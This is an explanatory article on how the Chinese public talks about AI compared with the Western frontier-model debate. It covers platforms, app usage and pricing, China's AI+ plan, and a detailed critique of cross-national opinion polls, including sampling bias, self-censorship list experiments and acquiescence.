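# How the Chinese public talks about AI, and how that differs from the Western debate over frontier models

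## Who is talking about AI in China and in the West, and where?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks people associate with thinking, such as answering questions, translating, drawing a picture or driving a car. Public debate about it has grown a lot since November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The debate differs between China and the West, which here means mainly the United States, along with Britain, Canada, Australia and western Europe where there are data. Many of the best-known people in the Western debate argue about how powerful AI will become and whether people can control it. People in China talk more about what the apps can do, what they cost and who will fall behind without them.

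The Western debate has its own vocabulary. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a program that a company trains on huge amounts of text and other data, and a chatbot is one way of using it. An agent is an AI system that goes beyond answering questions and carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Many leading American companies have made AGI or the most advanced possible model their goal, while Chinese companies have concentrated on practical uses, according to *Where are China's AI doomers?*, a New York Times article that the Malaysian newspaper The Star republished in 2026.

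An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. The usual fear about AI is that a system more capable than people will pursue aims its makers never intended, and that nobody will be able to stop it. "Doomer" is an informal and often dismissive word for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause such a catastrophe. A more neutral term is "catastrophe warning", which means a public claim that AI may escape control or kill on a vast scale. People who give such warnings don't necessarily think catastrophe is likely. Some would put the chance at a few per cent and still want governments to act.

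### The speakers

In the West, the heads of AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, are among the loudest voices, and they talk about the dangers of the frontier models their companies build. University researchers, campaigners who want development to slow down or stop, politicians and the press argue with them and with each other. Trade unions have been some of the most vocal critics. Hollywood actors, for instance, can bargain over AI through their union, SAG-AFTRA, which has an industry-wide contract. Americans who live near planned data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, have also become a political force.

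Several of these speakers have no real counterpart in China. The country has roughly 300 million union members on paper, but according to *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, from the English-language newsletter ChinaTalk, every legal union belongs to the state-run All-China Federation of Trade Unions. The Cornell sociologist Eli Friedman told ChinaTalk that the federation's officials must represent workers without confronting management or leading a strike. Opposition to data centres also rarely appears on the Chinese internet. In Guizhou, a province with many data centres, taxi drivers and other residents told a student doing fieldwork that the buildings had "pretty much no impact to ordinary people like us". This is probably partly because property rights are weak and partly because the United States is building far more data centres than China.

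The main speakers on AI in China are the state, technology companies, the technology press and users. The state speaks through policy documents and state media, which are party-state news outlets such as Xinhua, People's Daily and the English-language Global Times. Among the companies, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the start-up DeepSeek get most of the attention. Technology news sites such as Huxiu and 36Kr cover these companies closely for readers in the industry. Users comment on all of this in enormous numbers.

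### The platforms

China blocks Facebook, X and YouTube, so people there discuss AI on domestic platforms, which remove posts that the authorities forbid. Weibo, the closest equivalent to X, has short public posts and a list of trending topics that journalists use to gauge what the country is talking about. Weibo (2026) reported 561 million monthly users and an average of 254 million daily users in June 2026.

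WeChat is larger and much harder to observe. *Americans are busy getting angry and throwing a fit about AI*, an Associated Press report (Chan, 2026), describes it as a "super-app", used mainly for messaging but also for ordering food and making payments. Much of what people write there goes to friends, family and work groups, where outsiders can't search it. The exception is WeChat's public accounts, which work like newsletters. Newspapers, ministries, companies and individual writers publish articles, and subscribers read them and pass them on. Long essays on AI circulate this way. ChinaTalk cites one by the psychologist Yang Rui, on why young Chinese feel unprepared for the world they have entered, which had more than 100,000 reads by early June.

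Douyin is ByteDance's short-video app, the Chinese sister of TikTok. WeChat had 1.154 billion monthly users and Douyin 1.029 billion in the first half of 2026. Those figures come from the analytics firm QuestMobile by way of 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026), an item from the technology desk of the Phoenix news portal. The remaining platforms are smaller and have more of a character:

- Xiaohongshu, which foreigners know as RedNote, carries photographs, short notes and product tips, and many young city-dwellers use it as a search engine for everyday life.
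- Zhihu is a question-and-answer site, similar to Quora, where engineers and students write long answers on technical subjects.
- Bilibili hosts longer videos for a young audience, whose comments scroll across the picture as it plays.

Accounts of "what the Chinese internet thinks" tend to rely on Weibo because it is public and searchable. This is a limitation because WeChat has twice as many users.

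A quarrel over prices in 2026 gives a fair idea of ordinary AI talk on these platforms. In May ByteDance posted planned subscription fees for its chatbot Doubao on the App Store, including a monthly fee of 68 yuan (about $10). Global Times' *ByteDance's Doubao sparks attention over paid services plan* reports that the news went to the top of Weibo's trending list with the label "explosive". 虎嗅网's *豆包月活3.5亿后开启付费订阅，引发用户强烈反对* (2026) reports that it was top again in early June and that the topic passed 300 million views. The article also cites a popular comment whose writer promised to uninstall Doubao the day it formally began to charge, and a blogger's Weibo poll in which 88,000 of 91,000 votes were against paying. A business magazine first published the article on its WeChat public account, and the technology site Huxiu then reposted it, which is a typical route for such a text. The view count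 doesn't show how many people followed the topic (it is higher than Weibo's whole daily audience), and the poll counts only people who chose to vote.

### The tools people can use

More than 700 million people in China, about half the population, had used generative AI by June 2026, up from 602 million six months earlier. The count comes from an official body, the China Internet Network Information Center, and is reported in English in The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026). Commercial surveys give higher figures. In S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026), 89% of online adults said they used AI tools, while the official count equals a little over 60% of China's 1.125 billion internet users (Xinhua, *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges*, 2026). People who answer online surveys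 are probably keener on AI than other internet users. In mid-2025, 74.6% of generative AI users were under 40, according to Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025).

Nearly all of these people use Chinese products. S&P Global notes that China does not allow ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, and its respondents were most likely to use Doubao and DeepSeek. In QuestMobile's June 2026 ranking of downloaded apps, DeepSeek had 130 million monthly users, behind Doubao with 382 million and Alibaba's Qwen with 167 million. CIW's *China’s AI app market has one leader and one stalled challenger* (2026) notes that this ranking leaves out websites and the assistants that phone makers preinstall, which reach 755 million people. Although DeepSeek has fewer users than Qwen, people open Doubao and DeepSeek far more often than other AI apps. In September, the average Doubao user had 72 sessions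 and the average DeepSeek user 66, and each spent a little over two hours in the app, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026). By then, Doubao had 419 million monthly users.

Chinese users have many domestic generative AI services to choose from, with some 748 officially registered by the end of 2025, according to a report relayed by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). China Daily (2025) cited a survey in which more than 90% of users picked domestic models as their first choice, but this is weak evidence of what they prefer, because the best-known foreign models are not on the market in China. A few people use foreign models anyway. Global Times' *ByteDance launches paid Doubao Pro plans with AI agent capabilities* mentions that a Beijing newspaper asked 25 people in May 2026 whether they would pay for Doubao, and one of those who refused mainly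 used foreign models.

Most Chinese chatbots are free. Baidu began charging for a version of its Ernie Bot in late 2023 but stopped in early 2025 as free rivals multiplied, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok parent ByteDance plans tiered subscriptions for AI chatbot Doubao* (2026). To attract users around the Chinese New Year of 2026, Alibaba spent three billion yuan promoting Qwen, partly by subsidising bubble tea ordered through the app, and Tencent gave away one billion yuan in coupons, as The Business Times' *ByteDance’s AI chatbot Doubao wins China holiday battle with 100 million users* reports. ByteDance began selling a professional version of Doubao on 24 June, at 68, 200 or 500 yuan a month, but says the basic functions will stay free.

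Most Americans do not pay either, so this contrast is easy to overstate. HK01's *「豆包」正式推出付費版本引熱議* quotes Morgan Stanley's estimates that about 5% of chatbot users in the United States and between 0.3% and 3% in China paid in 2025. S&P Global's figure for China is 24%, but that is the share of survey respondents who say they pay for at least one AI tool of any sort. The two countries differ more in what free users get, since the full range of features usually requires a subscription in the United States.

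People mostly use the tools for everyday tasks. In the official count, 76% use them to answer questions. S&P Global found that 48% of Chinese users write or edit emails, CVs and reports with AI, about a quarter turn to it for company, and 16% use it for computer code, compared with 39% in India. So the typical Chinese user knows AI as a free chat assistant on a phone, and knows about the American frontier models from the news, if at all.

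### The government's plan

The state wants AI to be used far more widely. On 26 August 2025 the State Council, China's central government, published its AI+ plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, public administration and international cooperation. The State Council (2025) aims for the penetration rate of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have fully entered a "smart society" by 2035.

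Press reports, including the New York Times article, often describe the target as AI reaching 70% and then 90% of Chinese society. The official wording is narrower and vaguer. It refers to devices and agents, and the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, notes that the government has not explained how to measure penetration. A phone with a built-in assistant might count, and if so, the first target may not be far off.

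The full text of State Council (2025) shows the official tone better than the percentages do. It describes AI as creating jobs, tutoring pupils, helping diagnose the sick and keeping the elderly company. It also acknowledges that AI may lead to job losses, but treats them as a matter for good management, asking officials to assess employment risks and steer investment towards fields that create work.

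### Whose opinion is it?

The public, the technology elite and the state all talk about AI in China, and their views are easy to confuse. The public consists of ordinary users and workers, along with the many people who do not use AI. The technology elite are the founders, investors, senior engineers and commentators who make AI or follow it for a living. The state is the party, the government and their media. An editorial in People's Daily is evidence of what the state wants people to think, and an interview with a start-up founder is evidence about founders. Foreign coverage often wrongly treats such sources as measures of the public mood.

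Wang Hanyang, a Chinese technology entrepreneur and writer, left university in 2015 to start an AI company, and since 2020 has been travelling along a line from China's far north-east to its south-west. Wang told ChinaTalk that the Chinese people who explain China to American technology leaders are in their thirties and forties, grew up with fast economic growth and studied abroad, and that their lives have nothing to do with those of average Chinese people. Wang suggests that Westerners who hear a Chinese person talk about AI ask whether that person follows the latest investments of the Silicon Valley venture capital firm a16z, whether they listen to the American technology podcaster Lex Fridman, and whether they know which researchers Mark Zuckerberg has just hired for Meta. If so, Wang said, "they cannot possibly represent Chinese people".

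A venture-backed founder in Beijing is a limited guide to Chinese public opinion, partly because founders live very differently from most workers and from graduates who cannot find a first office job. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that 72% of Chinese workers do jobs that require their physical presence, such as factory work, construction or delivery, compared with 47% in the United States. Founders who listen to the same podcasts as Californian engineers will also have picked up the same topics, including AGI and existential risk, and a Western listener may mistake what they say for a Chinese view. That mistake can make the public look more worried about runaway AI than it is, or more confident about the economy.

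Wang, a founder who visits the United States fairly regularly, is hardly an average citizen either, and the same caution applies to sources who aren't founders. The New York Times article relies largely on scholars, investors and entrepreneurs when it cites national pride and faith in technology as reasons for Chinese optimism. The users in the Associated Press report are keen on AI. They include a retired IT engineer, a manager queuing outside a technology company for help with an AI agent, and a student who is using one to set up a business.

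China has taken up AI quickly, but warnings that it could end in disaster, which are prominent in the American debate, rarely come up in everyday Chinese conversation. In a KPMG survey, 69% of people in China said the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of Americans. People in China may disbelieve the warnings, have more pressing worries, or be careful about what they say.

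## What do opinion polls find in China and in the West?

Several polling organisations have asked people in China and in Western countries the same questions about AI. Chinese respondents are much more favourable towards AI in all of these polls, but the gap is widest on excitement and trust and considerably narrower on nervousness.

### Benefits, excitement and nervousness

The most recent large poll is the AI Monitor, which the polling company Ipsos has run every year since 2022. For the 2026 edition, Ipsos questioned 23,532 adults in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April. It asked whether they agreed with statements about "products and services using artificial intelligence". In China, 85% agreed that these have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38% in the United States. Some 83% of respondents in China and 33% in the United States agreed that such products make them excited.

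Ipsos also asks whether AI products make people nervous, and 64% of respondents in the United States and 40% in China said yes. The Chinese figure is high for a country that many foreign reports present as untroubled by AI. The two publics differ more in what they hope for from AI than in how uneasy it makes them. The gap between them is 24 percentage points on nervousness, compared with 47 on benefits and 50 on excitement.

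Excitement and nervousness are separate statements, so a respondent can agree with both. In China the two shares add up to 123%, which means that at least 23% of respondents were both excited and nervous, and that more than half of the nervous respondents were also excited. The American shares add up to 97%, so the two groups need not overlap, though some people surely belong to both. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes this mixture as increasingly common worldwide. The statement about nervousness doesn't specify a cause, so a respondent worried about scams or a child's homework is counted the same as one worried about human extinction.

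Opinion also varies within the West, according to the regional averages in the full report, Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026). In North America, 29% were excited and 65% were nervous, compared with 39% and 50% in Europe. The average for Asia and the Pacific was 64% excited and 52% nervous, so China is more excited and less nervous than the average for its region.

An earlier round of these numbers, which many people know as a Stanford survey, comes from the 2025 Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. In that poll, 84% of Chinese and 38% of American respondents were excited about AI. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) included the figures in *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index that compiles other organisations' polls. Ipsos gave Stanford the Chinese data for 2025, which may not appear in Ipsos' own reports. News items then leave out Ipsos'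 name. 凤凰网's *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (2026), an item on the Phoenix news portal, has "Stanford survey" in its headline, and the data-graphics blog FlowingData also credits a Stanford study. Readers who see "Ipsos" in one article and "Stanford" in another may think that two surveys agree, when there is only one. The Phoenix item also repeats a sensible caution from Bloomberg that the gap doesn't mean Chinese people see no risks.

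The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran an independent survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 69% of respondents in China and 35% in the United States think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. The American result is within three points of the one Ipsos got a year later, but the Chinese result is 16 points lower than Ipsos's. The wording may explain part of this difference. Melbourne and KPMG asked about "risks" where Ipsos asks about "drawbacks", and somebody who finds AI products useful and has few complaints about them could still think the technology risky. Both "about seven in ten" and "more than eight in ten" are defensible summaries of Chinese opinion.

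AI experts are more hopeful than the American public about AI's effects on the economy and medical care, so the public's pessimism does not simply come from the people who work on AI. In 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, meaning people who had written for or presented at AI conferences and whose work relates to AI. In the results, which Stanford HAI also reproduces, 69% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy over the next 20 years, compared with 21% of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. Few people in either group were hopeful about AI's effect on elections or personal relationships.

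There is no equally good comparison for China. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes an older survey of students at elite Chinese universities, in which 82.9% of men and 75.8% of women thought AI would do more good than harm. Ipsos finds similar shares among Chinese respondents generally. If the two surveys can be compared at all, they suggest that the elite and the wider public are closer on this question in China than experts and the public are in the United States.

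### Trust and enthusiasm

For its report *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (November 2025), the public relations firm Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025. Respondents rated their trust in AI on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as trust. By that measure, 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. Fewer than 100 Chinese respondents distrusted AI, too few for Edelman to analyse separately.

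News reports more often quote a different pair of Edelman figures, 72% for China and 32% for the United States. These come from interviews in autumn 2024 for the firm's annual Trust Barometer, and Axios' *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S* made them public. In that survey China came fourth, behind India, Nigeria and Thailand, while Canada (30%), Britain (28%) and Australia (25%) scored below the United States. The 72% still appeared in the Phoenix item in August 2026, nine months after Edelman published the newer number.

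The 72% and the 87% come from two separate surveys about a year apart. Chinese trust may really have risen in between. The British and German figures also rose, by eight and ten points, though the American one didn't change. But 15 points is a very large change for one year, and Edelman leaves the 72% out of its trend chart, which compares the 87% with 78% in November 2023. Across the three surveys, Chinese trust goes from 78% to 72% to 87%, and some of this movement probably comes from differences between the surveys. Even at 72%, Chinese trust is more than twice the American level.

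Edelman also asked how people felt about the growing use of AI and offered five answers: resistant, hesitant, comfortable, enthusiastic and passionate. It reports the last two as "embracing" AI and the first two as "rejecting" it. In China 54% embraced AI and 10% rejected it, while in the United States 17% embraced it and 49% rejected it. About a third of respondents in each country fell in between. These labels are stronger than the answers, since Edelman counts people who chose "hesitant" as rejecting AI. At least a third of the Chinese sample trusted AI without being enthusiastic about it, which fits poorly with descriptions of the public there as very keen on AI.

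Another set of questions asked people to choose the more likely of two futures. In China, 26% expected people like them to be left behind by generative AI rather than gain from it, compared with 49% in Germany, 54% in the United States and 58% in Britain. Answers varied with income in all four countries, but the national difference was bigger. Even the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents were less likely to expect to be left behind (36%) than the richest quarter of Americans (47%). Chinese respondents were also much more likely than Americans to think that AI would lift people out of poverty rather than push them into it (73% against 33%) and that it would reduce social divisions (74% against 34%). The gap was smaller on climate change, where 76% of people in China and half of Americans expected AI to help.

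Trust in AI differed by age in the Western countries but hardly at all in China. In Britain, 59% of people under 35 trusted AI, compared with 18% of those aged 55 and over. The figures for the same age groups were 40% and 23% in the United States, and 88% and 86% in China.

One of Edelman's results is harder to reconcile with Chinese optimism about AI. Among people who trust AI, 85% in China agreed that generative AI "is being forced upon me whether I want it or not", compared with 48% in the United States. Even among Americans who distrust AI, only 67% agreed. Perhaps Chinese schools and employers push the tools harder, or perhaps Chinese respondents are more inclined to agree with any statement in a poll, which would also inflate some of the favourable answers.

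The Edelman question closest to asking about catastrophe warnings listed 13 things that might make people more enthusiastic about AI, including hearing fewer media stories about "AI nightmare scenarios". In China 62% said this would help, compared with 38% in the United States. It scored lowest of the 13 in both countries, below better training and clearer information about errors. This is weak evidence, since "nightmare scenarios" could mean mass unemployment as easily as extinction, but it doesn't suggest that frightening stories are the main reason Americans aren't more enthusiastic about AI.

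### How often people use AI

Polls measure AI use in different ways, but all show higher use in China. In the newest survey, published by the bank Morgan Stanley in September 2026, 80% of Chinese respondents used AI for personal purposes at least once a week, compared with 54% of Americans. For weekly use at work, the shares were 77% and about 54%, according to 鲍 in *全球领先！一文读懂中国“消费端AI”战场*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Two months earlier, the Chinese figures were 75% for personal use and 74% for work.

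According to Xataka's *Hay una guerra que China ya le está ganando a EEUU*, the Chinese sample consisted of 2,000 people aged 18 to 59 in first- to fourth-tier cities (an informal ranking by size and wealth). The survey therefore left out villagers and people aged 60 and over, which helps explain why 80% is so far above the official count of about half the population. Xataka could not establish whom Morgan Stanley had surveyed in the United States.

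Much of this use takes place inside other apps. etailment's *China bei KI-Nutzung vorn* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley attributes China's lead to AI features in shopping, search and messaging apps, not to better models. In the previous month, 94% of the Chinese respondents had used a dedicated AI app, 83% had used AI within another app and 44% had used an agent. Some 64% used five or more AI tools.

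Other pollsters also find more use in China:

- S&P Global's 89% of Chinese online adults compares with just under half of American ones in S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026).
- In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, more than 80% of Chinese employees used AI at work regularly or semi-regularly, compared with about half in most North American and European countries.
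- Edelman's figures for weekly use at work are lower, at 60% of employees in China and 37% in both Britain and the United States.

People who rarely use AI give different reasons in China and the United States. Among those who used it less than once a month, 43% of Americans told Edelman they did not trust the technology, compared with 5% of Chinese respondents. In China, 23% said they had no opportunity to use it.

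Only a small minority of the Chinese AI users Citigroup surveyed in 2026 spent several hours a day with the tools. These heavy users trusted AI's answers more than other users did and relied on it more for work. Nearly half of all respondents had tried foreign AI tools, and the share was higher in larger cities. That is more than might be expected given China's restrictions on foreign models, although some respondents may have tried them only once.

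### Changes since 2022

The Ipsos series is the longest. According to Stanford HAI, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 by nine points in China, ten in France, twelve in Germany and five in Britain. In the United States the share barely moved, from 35% in the 2022 edition to 38% in 2026. Ipsos thinks attitudes worldwide have been fairly stable since a jump between the 2022 and 2023 editions, which it connects with the arrival of ChatGPT.

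Excitement about AI fell from 38% to 33% in the United States between 2025 and 2026, while in China it barely changed, going from 84% to 83%. The American decline widened the gap between the two countries from 46 to 50 points.

Edelman's figures show a similar split within the West. Between November 2023 and October 2025, trust in AI rose by ten points in Britain, nine in China and six in Germany, but by only two in the United States, which is within the margin of error. Britons and Germans are still far less trusting than people in China. But both series suggest that attitudes to AI have been improving from a low level in western Europe and have changed little in the United States.

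### What other countries think of Chinese AI

For a much-reported 2026 poll, the London consultancy Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, but nobody in China. Chen (2026) reported the results in June in *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*. The "trust" in the headline is the trust that people outside China place in Chinese models, though the poll is easy to mistake for evidence about Chinese opinion.

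In 11 of the 15 countries, respondents saw China as the leader in AI. At least 40% of people in Canada, Britain and France thought China was ahead of the United States, but 51% of Americans put their own country ahead and 24% put China ahead. Public First found that respondents trusted American models more than Chinese ones. The share who trusted a country's models minus the share who distrusted them was +16 for the United States and −8 for China.

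Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, *How People Around the World View AI*, also left China out. More respondents were concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Both polls help describe opinion in the West, but neither can be compared with a Chinese figure.

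### Which results more than one pollster has found

The table gives the main figures from polls that covered both countries.

| Poll | When | Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | March–April 2026 | More benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 38% |
| Ipsos | March–April 2026 | AI products make me excited | 83% | 33% |
| Ipsos | March–April 2026 | AI products make me nervous | 40% | 64% |
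| Melbourne and KPMG | Published 2025 | Benefits outweigh risks | 69% | 35% |
| Edelman, five-country poll | October 2025 | Trust AI | 87% | 32% |
| Edelman, annual barometer | Autumn 2024 | Trust AI | 72% | 32% |
| Edelman, five-country poll | October 2025 | Enthusiastic or passionate about its growing use | 54% | 17% |
| Edelman, five-country poll | October 2025 | Resistant or hesitant | 10% | 49% |
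| Morgan Stanley | Published September 2026 | Personal use at least weekly | 80% | 54% |
| Morgan Stanley | Published September 2026 | Use at work at least weekly | 77% | 54% |

The two best-supported findings are that people in China are about twice as likely as Americans to think AI does more good than harm, and that AI use is higher in China. Ipsos and the Melbourne and KPMG team reached the first finding separately, with different wording and in different years. Morgan Stanley, S&P Global, Edelman and the Melbourne team all report the second, though they disagree about how much higher use is.

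All the trust figures in the table come from Edelman. The Melbourne and KPMG survey partly supports them, because trust in AI at work was also high in China and only 40% to 48% in most of North America and Europe. The results on enthusiasm, being left behind and feeling forced to use AI come from a single Edelman poll of 1,000 people per country.

The findings on excitement and nervousness come only from Ipsos, although it has now asked about both several times. In its 2025 poll, too, fewer than half of Chinese respondents were nervous. Relying on one pollster matters most for the 40% nervousness figure, because it is the best general measure of unease about AI in China and no other pollster has a comparable one.

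## Can these polls be taken at face value?

Some of the gap between Chinese and Western opinion may come from how pollsters measure it. The people who answer online polls in China aren't typical of the country, and some of them may hide what they think. Others may say that AI does more good than harm without being enthusiastic about it.

### Who answers the polls

Most of the polls use online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to fill in questionnaires. At the end of 2025, 80.1% of people in China used the internet, according to Xinhua (2026), so online panels couldn't reach about one in five people, including young children.

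The people who join panels also differ from other internet users. In the technical notes to its international polls, Ipsos says its samples in China and similar countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and advises readers to treat them as the more "connected" part of it. For its survey with KPMG, the University of Melbourne team used a commercial panel company, Dynata, which supplied just over 1,000 respondents per country. The team tried to match each country's official statistics on age, gender and region, but fell short in China. People over 65 made up 10% of the Chinese sample instead of the expected 17%, and respondents were more urban than the population. About 76% had a university degree, compared with 56% of the American sample. In China's 2020 census, about 15% of the whole population had any higher education.

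The team then tested whether this mattered by comparing countries again with age and education held constant, in effect comparing a 40-year-old Chinese graduate with a 40-year-old graduate elsewhere. KPMG's report says that the pattern of results did not change and that the differences between countries remained large enough to be meaningful. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) says the same of the broader contrast between emerging and advanced economies.

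This is a good but incomplete reply to the objection. The team controlled for age and education but not for income or living in a city, and didn't report how much the gap narrowed. Statistical adjustment also can't supply the opinions of villagers who never joined a panel.

A rough calculation suggests how large the error could be. Suppose, fairly pessimistically, that Chinese graduates are 20 percentage points more likely than non-graduates to think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. If graduates made up 15% of the Melbourne sample instead of 76%, the Chinese result would fall from 69% to about 57%, still 22 points above the American one. The shortage of older people probably matters less, since Edelman found almost no difference in trust between young and old in China, at least among those it could reach online.

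American polls can avoid much of this problem. The research group Epoch AI surveyed 2,015 American adults in October for *Polling on AI usage* (2026), using a panel that Ipsos recruits by sampling postal addresses. The pollster chooses whom to invite, so keen internet users can't volunteer. The Melbourne figures for China don't come from a panel of this kind.

### Do respondents hide their opinions?

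Chinese citizens know that their government promotes AI, so a cautious person might give a pollster the safe answer instead of an honest one. Political scientists use a technique called the list experiment to estimate how common this self-censorship is.

Suppose researchers want to know how many people support a national leader. They split 2,000 respondents at random into two groups of 1,000. Everyone in the control group sees three harmless statements, such as "I like spicy food", and reports how many of them they agree with, but not which ones. Say the answers add up to 1,600. People in the treatment group see the same three statements plus a fourth, "I support the leader", and their answers add up to 2,300. Because the groups are random, they should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. The extra 700 must come from the fourth statement, which means that about 70% of people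 support the leader. The researchers also ask people directly whether they support the leader. If 92% say yes, about 22% of people claimed support they don't feel.

Respondents are protected because an answer of "two" doesn't reveal which two statements they agree with. But someone who agrees with none of the four isn't protected, since answering "none" reveals that they don't support the leader. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that few people would reject all at once. The method is also imprecise, and with groups of 1,000, the estimate could easily be seven points too high or too low.

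Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, put four such experiments into an online survey in China, using common questions about support for the regime. They found self-censorship of 16 to 22 percentage points on all four. They also warn that comparisons between countries may be biased if people hide their views more in one country than in another, which is a concern when comparing China with the United States. Self-censorship was most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Online panels tend to over-represent three of those groups, which could increase the effect of self-censorship on their results.

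A team at the University of Southern California found even more self-censorship in two online surveys in 2020, each with about 2,000 respondents. When asked directly, 94% of people in the June survey supported Xi Jinping and 86% thought China's system of government was the best for the country. In the list experiments, these shares fell to between 65% and 70% for Xi and just over 50% for the system. The team considers even these figures upper limits, because some respondents may still have worried about online surveillance.

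*Making the List*, a study of trust in China's central and local governments, also finds that people consistently overstate their trust, but by a smaller amount, 5 to 14 points. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) looks at how often people skip questions about their government, since more people should skip a question if it frightens them. In many authoritarian countries, people don't skip these questions more often, which casts doubt on the idea that citizens there widely fake their support. But the study also finds more self-censorship in countries with no electoral competition for the top office, and China is one of them.

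These experiments measured support for the regime, which is a much more sensitive subject than AI. Dai (2014) used a list experiment in Beijing to find out which subjects people are careful about, and found that they censored themselves especially on fundamental matters. The usefulness of a chatbot is hardly a fundamental matter. Chinese respondents also say plenty of unflattering things about AI, which they would not do if they were afraid to criticise it. In the Ipsos poll, 40% said that AI made them nervous, and most of the people in Edelman's survey who trust AI also felt that it was being forced on them.

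Results from other countries give a second reason to doubt that political pressure explains China's enthusiasm for AI. In Ipsos (2026), 79% of people in India and 74% in South Korea were excited about AI, compared with 83% in China, and both countries hold competitive elections. India also scored slightly higher than China on the Melbourne and KPMG scale of trust in AI, with 5.2 out of 7 against 5.0. These results show that a public can be this keen on AI without political pressure to say so, though they don't prove that Chinese respondents are candid.

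How far these polls can be trusted probably depends on what they ask. The Melbourne team also asked whether current laws and regulations are adequate to make AI safe, and the average score was 5.2 out of 7 in China, 3.7 in Germany and 3.3 in Canada. Criticising the rules means criticising the government that wrote them, so self-censorship could explain a good part of that difference. It is a weaker explanation for why people say they are excited about AI products.

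### What does a favourable answer mean?

Even honest answers can be misunderstood. Zilan Qian argues in the magazine Asterisk that the standard questions can't distinguish enthusiasm for AI from the belief that it is unavoidable. Qian compares AI to English lessons in China around 2000, when people called English beneficial because they associated it with modernity and the future, even if they had little practical use for it. People could say that AI has "more benefits than drawbacks" for the same reason. Qian says "trust" is just as vague, because it could refer to the technology, its answers, or the opportunities that people think they must not miss.

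Qian adds that people may be answering for the nation rather than for themselves. Chinese state firms laid off tens of millions of workers in the 1990s, and many people still regard the layoffs as painful but necessary for the country. By the same logic, a worker who expects to lose out from AI could tell a pollster that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Qian does not deny that some of the enthusiasm is real, but argues that nobody can tell from these polls how much.

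One Ipsos result seems to support this. In China, 79% of respondents said that they do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share among the Asia-Pacific markets Ipsos compared. The figure was 76% in Indonesia and 52% in Australia. Ipsos concludes that "use does not equal trust". The result also makes it harder to take at face value Edelman's finding that 87% of people in China trust AI. If the two samples are comparable, at least 66% of people both trust AI and don't always trust it, which is only possible if "trust" in Edelman's poll means something fairly loose.

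But the 79% doesn't show that people feel they have no choice. Anyone who has caught a chatbot inventing a fact should agree that they do "not always" trust AI. The statement also combines distrust with use, so agreement will tend to be higher in countries where more people use AI. Since 83% of the Chinese respondents in the same poll were excited about AI products, at least 62% must have been excited and have used tools they don't always trust. These people sound more like experienced users than reluctant ones.

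Other results count against Qian's stronger suggestion, that people accept AI for the country's sake while expecting to suffer from it. Ipsos found that people in China were more positive about what AI could mean for their own work than about its effect on the wider job market, the reverse of what that suggestion implies. In the 2025 edition of the Ipsos survey, 78% of Chinese respondents expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In KPMG's summary for China, 82% had personally experienced or observed benefits from AI. Many people apparently like AI because it has been useful to them.

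The Melbourne team's trust scale is also less vague than Edelman's. It combines seven questions, including whether people would rely on information from an AI system and share information about themselves with one. On this scale, 68% of people in China were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Qian could fairly answer that people also rely on things they can't avoid.

So Qian is right about the two questions that newspapers quote most often. The criticism is weaker for the question about excitement, because someone who merely puts up with AI has little reason to call it exciting. But excitement can include a fear of being left behind, and Qian's larger point is that the same person may feel both.

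### The habit of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. Survey researchers call this acquiescence and find more of it in some countries than in others. It matters here because Ipsos asks people to agree or disagree with statements, most of which are favourable to AI.

In Ipsos's poll, at most 40% of Chinese respondents could have been agreeing with every statement, because only 40% agreed that AI makes them nervous. If all of them were agreeing out of habit and are excluded, nearly three quarters of the remaining 60% were excited about AI, which is still more than twice the American figure. A milder habit of leaning towards "agree" only when unsure would be harder to detect. It would inflate both excitement and nervousness in China, so Chinese people might be even calmer about AI than the 40% suggests.

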